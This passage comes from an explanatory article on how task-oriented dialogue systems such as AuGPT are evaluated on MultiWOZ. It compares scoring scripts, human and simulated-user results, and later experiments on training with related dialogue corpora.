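The choice of scoring script affects the scores more than any remedy does. Nekvinda and Dušek, who also co-wrote the AuGPT paper, rescored 13 systems with one script, and AuGPT's success rate fell from a reported 72.9% to 60.5%. Neither figure matches the ablation's 67.3%. The versions in the ablation can still be compared with one another because they share a script.

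### What happened with human users

Kulhánek and colleagues entered AuGPT in the ninth Dialog System Technology Challenge, a 2020 contest in which crowd workers chatted with each system and judged whether it had completed their task. Li, Zhu and colleagues, who organised the contest, also checked the details each system gave against the database, since a worker can't tell whether a train number is real. They ranked systems by the average of the success rates with and without this check (*Multi-Domain Task Completion Dialog Challenge II at DSTC9*, 2021).

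The workers rated a version of AuGPT without the related corpora, which a simulator test had favoured, probably with a different release of the tool. AuGPT's human scores match those of Team 7 in the contest, so Team 7's simulator result also gives AuGPT's. One joint winner used PLATO-2, a model pretrained on dialogue. *A Hybrid Task-Oriented Dialog System with Domain and Task Adaptive Pretraining* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) describes the other, a GPT-2 system.

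| System | Workers, average | Workers' judgement alone | Also confirmed by the database | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuGPT without related corpora | 72.3% | 82.6% | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Organisers' baseline | 69.6% | 82.4% | 56.8% | 85.0% |
| PLATO-2 system | 74.8% | 79.4% | 70.2% | 93.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 74.8% | 80.8% | 68.8% | 91.4% |

AuGPT beat the baseline by 2.7 points with human users but lost to it by 27 points with the simulated user. Li and colleagues attribute part of the discrepancy to details that didn't match the database, but could not explain why it was so large. A simulated user that relies on rules and templates may also handle unexpected replies poorly, though nobody tested this.

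The 2.7-point lead is uncertain. AuGPT was tested on 500 conversations, and if the baseline was too, the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 points. The baseline is also a poor comparison for judging the remedies, because it consists of 76 small networks that each handle part of a conversation and doesn't use GPT-2. AuGPT's lead may therefore come from GPT-2's pretraining.

Kulhánek and colleagues also had expert annotators hold 130 conversations with the final system, which was trained with the related corpora. It completed 86.9% of the tasks, but 50 conversations contained at least one error. The most common mistake by far was giving details that were not in the database, which happened in 21 cases. In five errors, the system failed to ask a necessary question. For example, after a visitor had booked a train for one person and asked for a restaurant table, it entered one diner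 without asking. This resembles filling in Cambridge when nobody has named a destination, except that the value comes from earlier in the same conversation.

### Why a fixed test and a conversation disagree

On the fixed test set, the visitor's lines stay the same whatever the system says. *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a visitor who wants Indian food. The recorded clerk asked about the price range, and the visitor answered that expensive would be great. If the system sensibly asks about the area instead, the visitor still gives the answer about price, and the conversation stops making sense.

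Cheng and colleagues scored several systems both on a fixed test and in conversation with a simulated user trained on MultiWOZ. MTTOD had a success rate of 85.4% on the fixed test and 91.0% in conversation. It was the best system on the fixed test, while UBAR was the best in conversation. Training both the system and the simulated user by reinforcement learning raised success to nearly 98%, but the system was then tested with the same simulated user it had trained with. Cheng and colleagues also found that this training may reduce the quality of the replies.

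Good scores for the parts of a system don't guarantee a good conversation either. *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* (Takanobu et al., 2020) compared two models that track the dialogue state. TRADE had higher joint goal accuracy than SUMBT (48.6% against 46.7%), but an assistant using TRADE completed 22.4% of simulated conversations, while the same assistant with SUMBT completed 27.8%. Results from the simulated user agreed only moderately with those from human users. *The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge* (2019) notes that different teams came first with people and with the simulator in the contest the year before AuGPT's.

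Language models now play the simulated user, but small differences between systems are still hard to measure. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had simulated users talk to 25 assistants and a language model score the conversations. The resulting ranking disagreed with actual task success for under 1% of pairs of assistants that were far apart and 31% of pairs that were close. The versions compared in an ablation are usually close, but the 31% doesn't apply directly to AuGPT because ConvLab-2 checks success by rules rather than with a language model.

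Test results also depend heavily on who plays the user. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an assistant's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which language model played the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users volunteered more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong. A booking assistant that fails to ask for the travel day might therefore still pass a test with simulated users.

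### What AuGPT's ablation leaves open

Every version keeps at least one of the three remedies, so the experiment doesn't show how much they improve on plain fine-tuning. Removing one remedy at a time also measures only what it adds to the others. If related corpora and back-translation both mainly supply varied wording, each could look less useful than it would be alone.

The simulated user can't reveal domain bias any better than the test set can, because its requests come from the same Cambridge database. All the results come from one target dataset, which is large for the field, so they are weak evidence of what would work for a developer with a few hundred dialogues.

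Kulhánek and colleagues added the unlikelihood loss to make the wording more varied, but the ablation does not measure this. Nekvinda and Dušek counted 5,843 different three-word sequences in AuGPT's test replies, the second-highest number among the 13 systems, compared with 25,212 in the human clerks' replies.

### Later tests of the related corpora

In the same contest, Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller ablation on the same size of GPT-2. Plain fine-tuning on MultiWOZ gave 88% success with the simulated user. Training first on the conversations in related corpora, without their labels, raised this to 91%. They used only the parts of those corpora closest to MultiWOZ, such as restaurants, hotels and trains. Extra training on MultiWOZ's own conversations instead lowered success to 86%, and doing both gave 91%. If each version had 1,000 conversations, the 3-point gain is about twice its standard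 error, which is somewhat better evidence than AuGPT's 0.3 points.

In a newer test, *ESAinsTOD* (Teng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a much stronger model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, on MultiWOZ alone or together with other dialogue datasets. It added instructions and a schema to the training text for each dialogue instead of mapping all the slots onto one vocabulary. The schema lists the slots and possible values for the dialogue's subject. The table shows results on the original MultiWOZ test set. Results for the reduced training sets are averages over three random seeds.

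| Share of MultiWOZ training data | Success, MultiWOZ only | Success, with other datasets | Joint goal accuracy, MultiWOZ only | Joint goal accuracy, with other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76.2% | 79.1% | 47.7% | 50.4% |
| 10% | 80.7% | 82.2% | 48.9% | 51.5% |
| 20% | 82.4% | 84.2% | 51.3% | 52.9% |
| 100% | 84.9% | 87.1% | 54.9% | 55.9% |

The other datasets raised success by 1.5 to 2.9 points in every row. As in earlier experiments, the gain in joint goal accuracy shrank as the target data grew. On the corrected version, MultiWOZ 2.1, success rose 2.9 points, from 84.6% to 87.5%, while AuGPT gained 4.6 points.

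Changing the model mattered more. With 5% of MultiWOZ, PPTOD reached a success rate of 63.5% after earlier training on eleven dialogue corpora, while Llama 2 reached 76.2% without any such training. Teng and colleagues conclude that large models may not need a separate round of training on dialogue.

The format of the mixed data made a large difference. Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, all trained on the same mixture, had success rates of 85% to 87% with instructions and schemas, and 77% to 78% with an older method that omits both. The comparison doesn't include a Qwen model trained on MultiWOZ alone, so it doesn't show whether mixing datasets without instructions and schemas hurt performance. Llama 2, trained on five other datasets and no MultiWOZ data, completed 63.3% of the test dialogues with schemas and instructions and 9.5% without them.

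Mixing datasets lowered accuracy on BANKING77, though, from 94.35% for Llama 2 fine-tuned on that dataset alone to 92.89% after training on all the datasets. Teng and colleagues attribute the drop to BANKING77's terse labels, which have no descriptions. For instance, the mixed model often confused "card arrival" with "card delivery estimate" and misclassified 14 of the 80 messages with those two labels.
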